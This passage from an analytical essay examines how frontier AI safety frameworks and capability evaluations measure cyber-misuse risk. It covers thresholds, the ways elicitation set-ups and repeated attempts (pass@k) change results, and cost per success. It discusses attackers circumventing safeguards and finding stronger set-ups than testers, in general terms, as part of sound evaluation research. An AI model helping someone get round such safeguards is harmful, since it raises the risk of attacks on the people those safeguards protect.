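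For the less skilled group, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should be hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", which implies more than one try. A standard applied to each individual can still miss a large total risk. If a model gave each of 10,000 people an extra 0.1% chance of success, the change might seem insignificant for each person, but it would add ten successful attacks on average.

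The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions of the other two frameworks that applied in November 2025, which were OpenAI's second version, from April, and Google DeepMind's third, from September. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reproduces their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" level applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google's first level requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Calculating expected harm requires an estimate of how many people will attempt attacks and how often, but the wording of these thresholds doesn't include either figure.

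The Forum acknowledges the gap and leaves open how to define help that accumulates across many novices, as opposed to help that lets one actor carry out a large attack.

### What capability tests can miss

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because attackers may find a better set-up than the testers did. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a better set-up, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. With the original set-up, reaching 71% by retrying would have taken at least 24 attempts per flaw, and more if some flaws were harder than others.

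The limits calculated from failed runs, such as the 1.2% above, apply only to the tester's set-up. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A version of the model without safety training could give testers that advantage, but they would lose it if attackers could download or steal the model. NIST's draft suggests making test tasks at least as easy as the real ones, so that failure is stronger evidence of safety. It also acknowledges that testers can't reproduce all the experimenting people will do after release.

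Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even an accurate measure of a model's ability is a poor guide to harm, because risk also depends on how often attackers adopt a method and how much damage it does. They would therefore ask whether AI makes an attack cheaper, lets attackers reach more targets, reduces the skill required or helps them evade defences.

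Phishing is one of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's examples. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reports of phishing that year. Another organisation recorded a sharp fall that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers.

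The evidence on phishing is weaker than the general argument. The attack counts end in 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may be adopting AI gradually. Counting attacks also wouldn't show whether each one had become more likely to succeed.

Their call for economic measures is easier to accept, because a cost per success means little until we know what the actor would otherwise pay. If runs cost $4 and 1% succeed, a success costs $400 on average. Someone who now pays a specialist $5,000 would save about $4,600, but someone who can buy the same result for $300 would save nothing.

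### When k is too large

Many people who want thorough testing would allow repeated attempts wherever a real attacker could retry. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Extra attempts can also give early warning, since a success that takes 50 attempts today may take one with the next model or a better set-up.

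Pass@k can only rise as k grows, so with no limit on k almost any model will eventually look dangerous. Someone guessing at random on four-option questions will get 94% of them right at least once in ten tries. The table compares two models on tasks of equal difficulty, at $4 per attempt.

| Attempts | Cost | Model that succeeds 1% of the time | Model that succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
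| 1 | $4 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 250 | $1,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 5,000 | $20,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

A threshold of 50% would flag neither model after one attempt, only the stronger one after 250, and both after 5,000. If the actor has $1,000, flagging the weaker model after 5,000 attempts is a false alarm. Developers may respond to false alarms with restrictions that also block legitimate security work. A threshold that every model crosses also can't help developers decide which models need the strongest safeguards.

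A tester who worries about underestimating the actor can add an explicit safety margin, for example by doubling the assumed budget, instead of letting k grow without limit. The EU Code requires a similar margin, which must account for the possibility that testers didn't get the model's best performance.

Testing in stages can also reduce false alarms. NIST's draft suggests starting with tests that take few resources and moving to more precise ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. A tester could start with a large k and a lenient check. If the model still fails, the more precise test is less necessary. If it succeeds, the tester can repeat the evaluation with the actor's real budget and verifier.

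It also helps to compare the model with existing tools. If an older model that anyone can download succeeds 90% of the time on a $1,000 budget, a new model that succeeds 92% of the time on the same budget is little cause for alarm. But the comparison should include cost per success, because with a large enough k both models will score close to 100% even if one is much cheaper to use. In the table, a success costs $400 on average with the better model and $4,000 with the weaker one, so an actor with many possible targets could achieve ten times as many successes for the same money.
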